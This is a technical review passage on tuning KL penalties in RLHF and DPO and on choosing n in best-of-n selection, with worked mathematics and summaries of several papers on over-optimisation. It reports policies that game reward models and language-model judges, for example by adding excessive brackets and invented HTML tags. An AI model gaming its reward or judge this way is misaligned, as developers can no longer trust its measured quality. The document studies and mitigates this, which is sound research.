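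If each pair appears only once in the data, its preferred answer always wins. The loss then keeps falling as $g$ grows, whatever β is, so no finite gap fits the data perfectly. How far the policy moves depends on β, when the developer stops training, and how the network generalises across pairs.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β for each training pair. Trying several values would normally mean training several models, but the formula for the tilted policy offers a shortcut. If $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy at β, the best policy at $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to

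$$p(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{\lambda},$$

because raising $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$. The method applies this at each token to estimate how the current model would behave under a slightly stronger or weaker penalty. It needs no extra run of the base policy, since DPO already computes that model's outputs. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the half-trained model is the optimal policy for its current β.

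### How developers choose a value

The most direct method is to train models with several values of the KL coefficient and ask people which model is best. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the report on InstructGPT, plots human ratings against the coefficient. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

Human comparisons are noisy as well as expensive. Ziegler and colleagues compared models on 1,024 samples, with three labellers per sample. For two equally good models, sampling alone gives the win rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The researchers thought the variation between training runs was larger, but they could not estimate it.

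People can also reward the wrong thing. Labellers preferred the summaries of one Reddit-trained model to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If developers had chosen β by asking the same labellers to compare models, they would have picked the value that produced the most convincing copying.

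Many researchers therefore use another model as the judge. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method they compared by win rate, as judged by a gold model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues searched over penalty strengths separately for each model size. In one set of experiments, they also stopped training early based on a win rate judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

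Saving checkpoints and keeping the best one takes less compute than a sweep, because a single run covers many KL divergences. Picking the best checkpoint adds some error, since it may have scored well on the test prompts by chance. In the bound that Tang and colleagues prove, choosing among 20 checkpoints instead of testing one fixed in advance increases the allowance for sampling error by about 26% at 95% confidence.

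Other developers discard training runs whose KL divergence is too high. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched initial KL coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 under an adaptive controller and discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because it associated higher values with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Limits on computing time can also affect the choice of penalty. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) chose relatively high KL penalties of 0.2 and 2 so that their runs would come close to convergence in the limited computing time available.

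### Published values

| Source | Setting | Task or use |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Target of 6 or 10 nats | Story continuations of 24 tokens |
| Ziegler and colleagues | β = 0.1 or 0.03 | Summaries of news articles or Reddit posts |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Best β about 0.01–0.02 | Following instructions |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* | Initial β 0.2–0.4, final KL at most 20 | Writing in several styles at once |
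| Zhao and colleagues | β = 0.2 or 2 | Replies of up to 20 or 100 tokens |
| Ono and colleagues | β = 0.01 | Summaries of Reddit posts |
| Lambert, on open-instruct | β = 0.05 | Default in an open training codebase |
| Lambert, on GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax | β = 0 | Recent open recipes, including agents that use tools |

The nonzero coefficients span a factor of 200, but much of that range reflects different reward scales, because β has the same units as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to give its scores a standard deviation of 1 on the base policy's outputs, so β = 0.1 meant a penalty of a tenth of a standard deviation per nat of KL divergence.

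Some training algorithms rescale the reward on every prompt. GRPO, a common successor to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the KL penalty relative to the original reward varies from prompt to prompt, even though the developer sets β only once. Suppose a checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.05. If half the answers in a group are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the penalty per nat equals 0.025 of the reward for a right answer. If one in sixteen is right, it equals 0.012.

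*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method whose reward scale can't be known in advance. The method compares a teacher model before and after reward-based training, and rewards a student for each token that the training made more likely. This reward is the log ratio of the teacher's probabilities for the token after and before training. At the optimum, it equals the teacher's original reward divided by the teacher's own β, plus a constant. A teacher trained at β = 0.01 would therefore produce signals ten times larger than one trained on the same reward at β = 0.1, and the student's developer may not know which β was used. To handle this, the method adjusts the student's coefficient during training, using the sign of the average token reward instead of a KL target.

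A KL target in nats doesn't depend on the reward's units, but what it means still depends on the length of the text and on the base policy. A target of 10 nats over a 24-token continuation averages about 0.42 nats per token. For the story task, Ziegler and colleagues built a decoding temperature of 0.7 into their base policy, so their targets are distances from that sharper distribution.

A small β may hardly limit the divergence. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy's divergence is $1/(2\beta^2)$, which is 50 nats at β = 0.1 and more than 550 at β = 0.03. The story targets of 6 and 10 nats would need a β of 0.29 or 0.22. Real scores do not stay Gaussian that far into the tail, but the calculation suggests that a small coefficient mainly slows the growth in divergence. The final divergence then depends partly on the number of training steps. On a simulated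 sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues found that after 2 million samples their policies were well short of the best possible reward for their divergence, and that further training closed most of the gap.

In these sources, developers say they chose their numbers to make runs comparable, keep text readable, improve ratings and work within limited computing time. The closest thing to a safety limit is the rule of discarding runs with a divergence above 20, which came from experience with repetitive text in one style-writing project.

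### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have dropped the KL penalty. These models often train on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of recipes without the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. But Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as keeping the penalty for stability, so the two accounts may refer to different Kimi models.

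The main argument for dropping the KL penalty when a checker supplies the reward is that a correct checker stays as accurate when the policy moves away from its starting point, so the penalty slows learning without protecting anything the checker measures. Dropping it also avoids running a second model on every response. Lambert regards checkable rewards as much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. He shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million samples while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, and he calls this a healthy shape.

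The argument depends on how reliable the checker is. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one version, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged the answer by comparing it with the correct one. The table gives accuracy on test problems. "Gradient penalty" is their own method, which replaces the KL penalty.

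| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty but was 55.5% with one. In the smaller model's runs, the researchers saw the policy add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. They repeated only the 0.5-billion-parameter runs with different seeds, but the larger model's gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

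Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty is based on the idea that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to the network would make the reward fall steeply. Training subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient, which favours flatter regions. The penalty does not limit how far the policy moves from the base policy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could still favour an exploit on a broad plateau, although they did not see this happen.

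A second argument for keeping a penalty is that a model may lose older skills as it drifts. Lambert cites a study in which forgetting correlated closely with the divergence measured on the new task ($R^2 = 0.96$). The study also found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions near the starting policy even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own outputs. Developers who drop the KL term partly rely on this tendency.

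Developers also use other limits alongside the KL penalty. PPO and many of its successors compare the probability of each token with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further out no longer improves the training objective. This clipping restrains each update, but not the total change over many updates. Ten successive increases of 20% would make a rare token about six times as likely.

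Recent agent recipes concentrate on this short-range limit. An agent may take more than 20 turns per task, some of its text may come from an older copy of the policy, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. In TMax, a recipe Lambert co-wrote for training terminal-using agents, instability did not appear below five turns but grew beyond 10. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses no KL penalty (β = 0).

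One replacement, DPPO, stops learning from a token when its probabilities under the sampling and training policies are too far apart, measured by their difference instead of their ratio. If a token's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 0.002. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio is 1.4 and the difference is 0.2. A limit on ratios would restrict the first change more tightly, although the second alters the model's behaviour far more. None of these rules measures distance from the original model, so they can prevent a crash while allowing the model to drift slowly towards an exploit.

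### Moving the reference policy

A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum, the tilts accumulate, and after $i$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_i(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimal policy for a single round with coefficient $\beta/i$. Five rounds at β = 0.1 amount to one round at 0.02, so resets weaken the overall limit even though β never changes.

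Ackermann and colleagues tested whether lowering β from the start would work as well as resets. They trained Pythia and Qwen models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they plotted gold score against divergence at a range of fixed coefficients, and none of the weaker penalties matched the resets. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries in 62% of comparisons with a tuned fixed penalty and 78% with resets. Resets also added 16 points for the smallest Qwen model and 8 for the 2.8-billion Pythia model, but made little difference for the 1.5-billion Qwen model.

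Their explanation is that after each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient grows. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current outputs, so the next round starts from a policy that the reward model can score more accurately. Resetting too early would lose this benefit, but waiting takes many more training steps. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than a KL penalty for one of three model sizes and worse for the other two, so they can't reliably replace the penalty.

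### Changing which responses drive the update

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not identify the responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Ono and colleagues designed SignCert-PO to identify them. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above their group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If the reward model puts a response on the wrong side of the average, the update reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

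The method estimates how easily that could happen. A reward model usually ends by multiplying a list of internal features by a list of weights. Let $A_j$ be response $j$'s score minus the group average, and $d_j$ the distance of its features from the group's average features. The smallest change to the weights that would flip the sign of $A_j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{d_j}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each response's contribution by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both score 1 point above average, with feature distances of 2 and 10, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The first has $\Delta = 1/2 = 0.5$ and keeps 60% of its weight. The second has $\Delta = 1/10 = 0.1$ and gets a weight of −1, so training pushes its probability down instead of up. The developer sets $\varepsilon$ by choosing a quantile. A quantile of 0.4 reverses the updates for the 40% of responses with the most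 fragile signs (the smallest $\Delta_j$).

On Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, gold reward under ordinary training at β = 0.01 peaked near a KL divergence of 100 and then declined. The final win rate was 21%, compared with 60% for SignCert-PO at the same β. Even at its peak, the ordinary run had a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO had at the end of training. In the 2022 gold-model experiment, the KL penalty acted only like early stopping, whereas SignCert-PO reached a higher gold reward at a lower divergence.

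SignCert-PO still needed the KL term. At β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, while at 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Ackermann and colleagues used the same task, Pythia model size and gold-model judge as the SignCert-PO paper, and their tuned KL penalty reached 62%, about the same as SignCert-PO's 60%. The two papers used separately trained starting policies and reward models, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, it seems that a method can look much better than a KL penalty when the penalised run has gone past its peak.

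### Clipping the penalty itself

A few responses can have enormous log ratios, and their penalties make training erratic. Developers therefore often cap the log ratio at a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 10$, a response with a log ratio of 50 gets the same penalty as one with a log ratio of 10, so the cap removes the extra penalty for the responses whose probabilities have moved furthest from the reference model's.

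Tang and colleagues derive a rule for $\tau$ from this trade-off. With rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts and $m$ responses per prompt, their bound on the gap between the measured objective and the true one contains two terms that depend on the threshold:

$$(1 + 2\beta\tau)\,a + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|\ell| - \tau,\,0)\big], \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nm}}.$$

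Here $\ell$ is a response's log ratio and $\delta$ is the chance we accept that the bound fails. The first term covers sampling noise, which grows with $\tau$. The second is the penalty that clipping removes. As $\tau$ rises, the first term grows at a rate of $2\beta a$ and the second shrinks at a rate of $\beta$ times the share of responses above the threshold. The bound is therefore smallest when that share equals $2a$.

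With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule clips the most extreme 14% of responses. With 10,000 prompts it clips 4.4%. The coefficient β cancels out, so developers cannot use the rule to choose it. With 19 prompts or fewer, the rule sets the threshold to zero, which removes the penalty and shows how cautious the bound is about noise. Tang and colleagues call the procedure a heuristic when the developer picks $\tau$ from the same data that the bound covers. The rule is also designed to minimise a measurement error, not to find the policy with the highest true reward.

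### Average reward and rare bad outputs

All the methods above evaluate a policy mainly by its average performance. A failure that occurs once in a million responses barely changes the average, but it would happen about a thousand times in a billion uses. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy produces it during training, so training corrects a failure less often as it becomes rarer.

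A strong KL penalty can also preserve bad outputs, because it penalises any change from the base policy, including improvements. When β = 2, the optimal policy gives a response that scores −7 about 3% of its original odds against one that scores 0. When β = 0.2, even a response that scores −5 has less than one ten-billionth of its original odds.

Zhao and colleagues address the sampling problem with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find the policy's failures. The second model is trained to sample from the distribution proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)/T}$, which favours low-scoring responses that the current policy might still write. Training then lowers the policy's probability of writing those responses, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the policy's own samples.

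In a small test without a KL penalty, a model completed the prompt "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and the researchers calculated the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly but then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further at nearly the same average reward.

They then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, using the KL coefficients of 0.2 and 2. They counted a response as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one, and measured average return as reward minus the KL penalty. They compared the best combinations of average return and bad-output rate that each method reached. With the smaller model, RePULSe improved on the alternatives where the bad-output rate was already low. With the larger model, it had the better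 trade-off overall, although it made half as many policy updates.

The researchers used the same reward model to train the policies and to classify responses as bad, so the test would have missed harmful responses that the reward model scored too highly. The test also could not measure very rare failures. For the larger model, the researchers drew 10,000 responses from each trained policy, and a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure.

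RePULSe's advantage also depended on the strong penalties. At lower KL coefficients, the policy was still improving when training ended, and RePULSe did much worse than ordinary runs that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform them again with enough computing power, but they lacked the resources to test this.

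## How many samples should a system choose between when it answers?

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure after training, by having a model write $n$ answers to a prompt and using the one that a reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-$n$, leaves the network unchanged, so a developer can choose a different $n$ for each request. More samples take more computing time, and beyond some number they can also make the answers worse.

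### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a model writes $n$ equally good answers, and the proxy's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The proxy is unbiased on any single answer, but best-of-$n$ picks the answer with the highest score, which is the one whose error is most in its favour. On average, the winner's score is 1.5 points too high with 10 answers, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term borrowed from auctions.

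The winner's curse alone doesn't make a large $n$ harmful. When answers differ in quality, independent errors of this kind slow the rise in true quality as $n$ grows but don't reverse it. True quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse towards the top of its ranking.

### The hacking threshold

Only the ranking matters to best-of-$n$, so Khalaf and colleagues replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the base policy's answers. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at percentile $u$. The average true reward of best-of-$n$ is then

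$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The paper defines the hacking threshold as the largest setting beyond which true reward is always lower than at that setting. But every setting past the peak also meets this condition, so the peak is the smallest setting that meets it, not the largest.

They then set out to prove that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem requires two things of the method. A higher setting must shift probability towards higher percentiles, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with $u$. The rate at which the log density changes with the setting must also rise with $u$. Best-of-$n$ satisfies both conditions, because the ratio is $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2-n_1}$ and the rate is $1/n + \ln u$. True reward only has to be bounded and non-negative.

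The theorem needs a further condition. Take $r(u) = u - u^9 + u^{400}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The average of $u^k$ under best-of-$n$ is $n/(n+k)$, so

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+9} + \frac{n}{n+400}.$$

This is 0.40 for one sample, 0.51 for three, 0.24 for 55 and 0.72 for 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof uses a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function averaged in the proof changes with $n$. The conclusion holds if $r$ has only one peak or one trough. Unless a developer knows that $r$ has this shape, they can't be sure that true reward will keep falling once it starts to fall.

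The paper distinguishes four patterns by the slope of $r$ at the two ends of the ranking.

| Pattern | Slope at the lowest percentiles | Slope at the highest percentiles | True reward as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Up or flat | Up or flat | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Down or flat | Down or flat | Falls |

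The slope at the top determines what happens at very large $n$, but the slope at the bottom is a poor guide to how average true reward first changes as $n$ increases, because even best-of-two depends on the whole range of percentiles. For example, if $r(u) = 1 + u - 2u^2$, true reward rises over the lowest quarter of the ranking and then falls, a pattern listed as hacking in the table. Yet the average drops from 0.83 with one sample to 0.67 with two.

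### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-$n$ picks one of its $n$ answers at random, with weights that favour high proxy scores, so a single inflated score is less likely to determine the result. If a batch from the four-action example contains C, C and D, ordinary best-of-three always returns D, while soft best-of-three at $T = 5$ returns it 67% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson as an alternative with one setting, $\mu$, instead of two. The program draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one so that there is always at least one answer, samples that many answers and keeps the best. The winner falls below percentile $u$ with probability $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, and differentiating this gives the density

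$$(1 + \mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson closely approximates an exponentially tilted policy. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it needs at most 0.007 nats more KL than exact tilting to reach the same average score, while ordinary best-of-$n$ comes within about 0.02 nats. Its main advantage is therefore probably that its parameter $\mu$ can take any positive value, whereas $n$ must be a whole number. The resemblance to tilting concerns only the proxy score, so it doesn't protect against errors in the proxy.

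### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is the same researchers' procedure for choosing $n$, $T$ or $\mu$. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and searches for the setting at which a small change has no effect on average true reward. For best-of-$n$, that means solving

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

and rounding the answer to a whole number. The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. At $n = 10$ this percentile is 90.5%, so raising $n$ slightly moves probability from answers below that point to answers above it. At the threshold, the true reward gained above it equals the true reward lost below.

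An invented curve makes this concrete. Let $r(u) = u - u^{100}$, so that true reward follows the proxy's ranking up to about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The average true reward and its slope are

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}, \qquad f'(n) = \frac{1}{(n+1)^2} - \frac{100}{(n+100)^2}.$$

The slope is zero when $n + 100 = 10(n+1)$, which gives $n = 10$.

| Samples $n$ | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
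|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.09 |

Best-of-100 is no better here than a single random answer, although the proxy ranks its choices far higher.

For soft best-of-$n$, the condition is that the covariance between true reward and percentile is zero. HedgeTune calculates this covariance within each batch of $n$ answers, weighting each answer by its probability of being picked, and averages over batches. If the covariance is positive, higher-ranked answers in a batch still tend to be better, so lowering $T$ would help. If it is negative, $T$ is already too low. The paper's theorem does not cover soft best-of-$n$, and the researchers report that simple density estimates made the search numerically unstable. The covariance is also zero where true reward is at a minimum, so a developer should check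 true reward on both sides of any solution.

The procedure needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every sample. The calibration can be no more accurate than those scores. It also needs many scored answers near the top of the ranking. Half of the answers that best-of-100 returns come from the top 0.7%, and a set of 500 scored answers contains only three or four in that range.

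### Testing the procedure

In the first test, a small Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. An existing reward model's scores served as the true reward. The researchers gave the proxy the same scores, except that they reversed the order of the best summaries. They varied the reversed group from the top 5% to the top 20%, and counted how often the chosen summary's true score beat a random summary's by at least 10%.

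On this measure, best-of-$n$ and best-of-Poisson both improved at first and then got worse, and HedgeTune found the peaks. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-$n$ at its best temperature did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-$n$ from around 50 samples onwards. Because the researchers built the fault into the proxy, the test checks the search procedure but gives little evidence of how often real proxies fail this way.

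The second test used proxies whose faults arose in training instead of being designed. The dataset had 1,000 prompts, each with 12,600 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A gold model trained on human preferences had scored every answer. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's preferences, either clean or with 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then used the proxies to score the answers to 800 of the prompts.

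Hacking was worse with wrong labels and with less training data. Where hacking occurred, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen temperature reached the same peak true reward as best-of-$n$ and then stayed almost level as $n$ grew. With some proxies, true reward fell from the second sample onwards, so the best choice was to take one answer and ignore the proxy. With others, true reward fell or stayed flat and then rose at high $n$, so a developer who tested only small values would have missed the improvement. The researchers left that pattern for later work.

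### What best-of-n can guarantee

A developer without true scores might at least know how accurate the proxy is on average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* works out what best-of-$n$ can guarantee from that alone. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers, and compare best-of-$n$ with some better policy whose coverage (its average likelihood ratio) is $C$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-$n$ falls short of that policy by at most

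$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term reflects the risk that none of the $n$ answers is good enough, and it shrinks with more samples. The second is the loss caused by the proxy's errors. To see why it grows with $\sqrt{n}$, suppose that the proxy overrates a fraction $1/n$ of answers by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ and scores the rest correctly. Its root-mean-square error is then $\varepsilon$. Best-of-$n$ draws at least one of the overrated answers about 63% of the time, and picking one can reduce the true reward by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The paper proves that such cases exist for any large $n$, so a tighter proof would not remove the second term.

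With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is smallest at about 220 samples, where it is 0.22. If the proxy's error were a tenth as large, the best $n$ would be about 1,000 and the bound would be 0.048, only 4.6 times smaller. No method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and this floor falls tenfold when the proxy's error does. Best-of-$n$ can't match that rate in every case, even if the developer knows $C$ and $\varepsilon$ exactly, because a larger $n$ finds better answers but also loosens the only restraint on the proxy.

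The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs by penalising chi-squared divergence with a coefficient $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty is

$$\pi(y) = p(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - s}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and the cut-off $s$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its score above the cut-off, whereas tilting makes it grow exponentially. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.02$, the cut-off is 0.8 and the top answer becomes ten times as likely as under the base policy. That factor stays at ten however many samples the program draws.

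To apply the formula, the program draws $n$ answers and uses their scores to estimate $s$. It then goes through a set of samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random draw. This method needs roughly $1/\beta$ samples, whereas sampling from a tilted policy in the same way can take $e^{1/\beta}$. For $1/\beta = 10$, that is about 10 samples instead of 22,000.

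Once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

and drawing more samples does not raise this bound. The best choice is $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, which makes all three terms equal. In the example with $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.0025 and the terms add up to 0.12, about half the bound for best-of-$n$. Actual performance can still drop as $n$ grows if it starts out better than the guarantee, but it can't drop below it.

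The researchers tested both methods on school and competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with up to 8,192 samples. On GSM8K, with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the base model and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-$n$ did slightly better than the new method. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best $\beta$ for each case. The researchers suspect that right-or-wrong tasks favour best-of-$n$, because the ideal policy for such tasks raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen $n$ is then close to optimal.

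Aminian and colleagues find a similar trade-off in soft best-of-$n$, where their bound has three parts. The first shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is $T\ln C$, the loss from not always choosing the top answer, where $1/C$ is the base probability of the truly best answers. If that probability is 1% and $T = 0.05$, this part is 0.23. The third comes from the proxy's errors and grows as $T$ falls, because it then depends less on the average squared error and more on the largest error. If the proxy's largest error is big enough, an intermediate temperature therefore gives the best bound.

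For ordinary best-of-$n$, Aminian and colleagues' bound depends on the proxy's largest error and doesn't grow with $n$. This is compatible with the $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ result, which assumes only a small average error. A proxy that is never wrong by more than 0.01 can do little damage at any $n$, but one that is wrong by 0.01 on average may be badly wrong about a few rare answers. They tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, using a language-model judge as the true reward. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large $n$, and soft selection reduced the fall.

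### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A chi-squared penalty treats rare answers with the same score alike, even if the proxy is more likely to misjudge some of them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) considers this too conservative and instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. A small network is trained on ordinary answers from the base model to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error tends to be small for answers like those and large for unusual ones. The system subtracts $\lambda$ times the squared prediction error from the proxy score, then picks the answer with the highest result. The check takes about as much compute as running the reward model again.

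They tested the method with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), a reward model called OASST, and up to 512 samples. The error-predicting network was trained only on answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two test sets, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), were outside its training data. The table gives accuracy at the best $n$ and at $n = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
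|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The paper's text describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising throughout, but these figures show a drop of 1.5 points after the peak, compared with nearly 8 points without the penalty. On the two unfamiliar sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model apparently did more harm than good there, which limits what adjusting its scores could achieve.

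In one of the paper's examples, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 for a question about laundry was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the improvement may therefore come from preferring answers in the expected format. The penalty could also reject an excellent answer because it is unusual, and none of these tasks is a good measure of that loss, since they are scored only on the final answer.

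Larger error-predicting networks predicted the features more accurately but made selection worse. They also predicted the features of unusual answers well, so they failed to flag those answers.

### Choosing another setting instead of n

All these methods reduce the damage from a large $n$, but each has its own setting that developers can push too far, which causes a similar problem. In an invented example, an answer's proxy score is its percentile $u$ and its true reward is $r(u) = u - u^{100}$. Random answers then have an average true reward of 0.49.

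| Method | Good setting | True reward | Setting that optimises too hard | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $n = 10$ | 0.82 | $n = 100$ | 0.49 |
| Soft best-of-$n$, very large $n$ | $T = 0.09$ | 0.81 | $T = 0.01$ | 0.49 |
| Best-of-Poisson | $\mu = 10$ | 0.81 | $\mu = 100$ | 0.49 |
| Chi-squared penalty | $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.84 | $\beta = 0.0003$ | 0.48 |

Moving the choice from $n$ to another setting can still be worthwhile. With a fixed $T$ or $\beta$, extra samples eventually add little optimisation pressure, so developers can choose $n$ to fit their computing budget. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* recommends this, although the ideal $\beta$ depends on the coverage and the proxy's error, which developers usually don't know. The new setting may also need less precise tuning. In Yu and colleagues' caution experiments, $\lambda$ was a mixing weight, from 0 for the reward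 model alone to 1 for the penalty alone. At 512 samples, GSM8K accuracy was 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1, but only 72.5% at 0.2. They expect the best weight to vary with the task and the reward model, and they found these values by checking answers against the correct ones.

The best method also depends on how developers measure success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace average true reward with the win rate, the chance that one answer beats another in a direct comparison. Best-of-$n$ can still over-optimise by this measure, but they propose a variant that provably avoids this while keeping optimal statistical performance. They also prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal for the win rate. However, the win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so a system that is slightly better 99 times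 and disastrous once still has a win rate of 99%.

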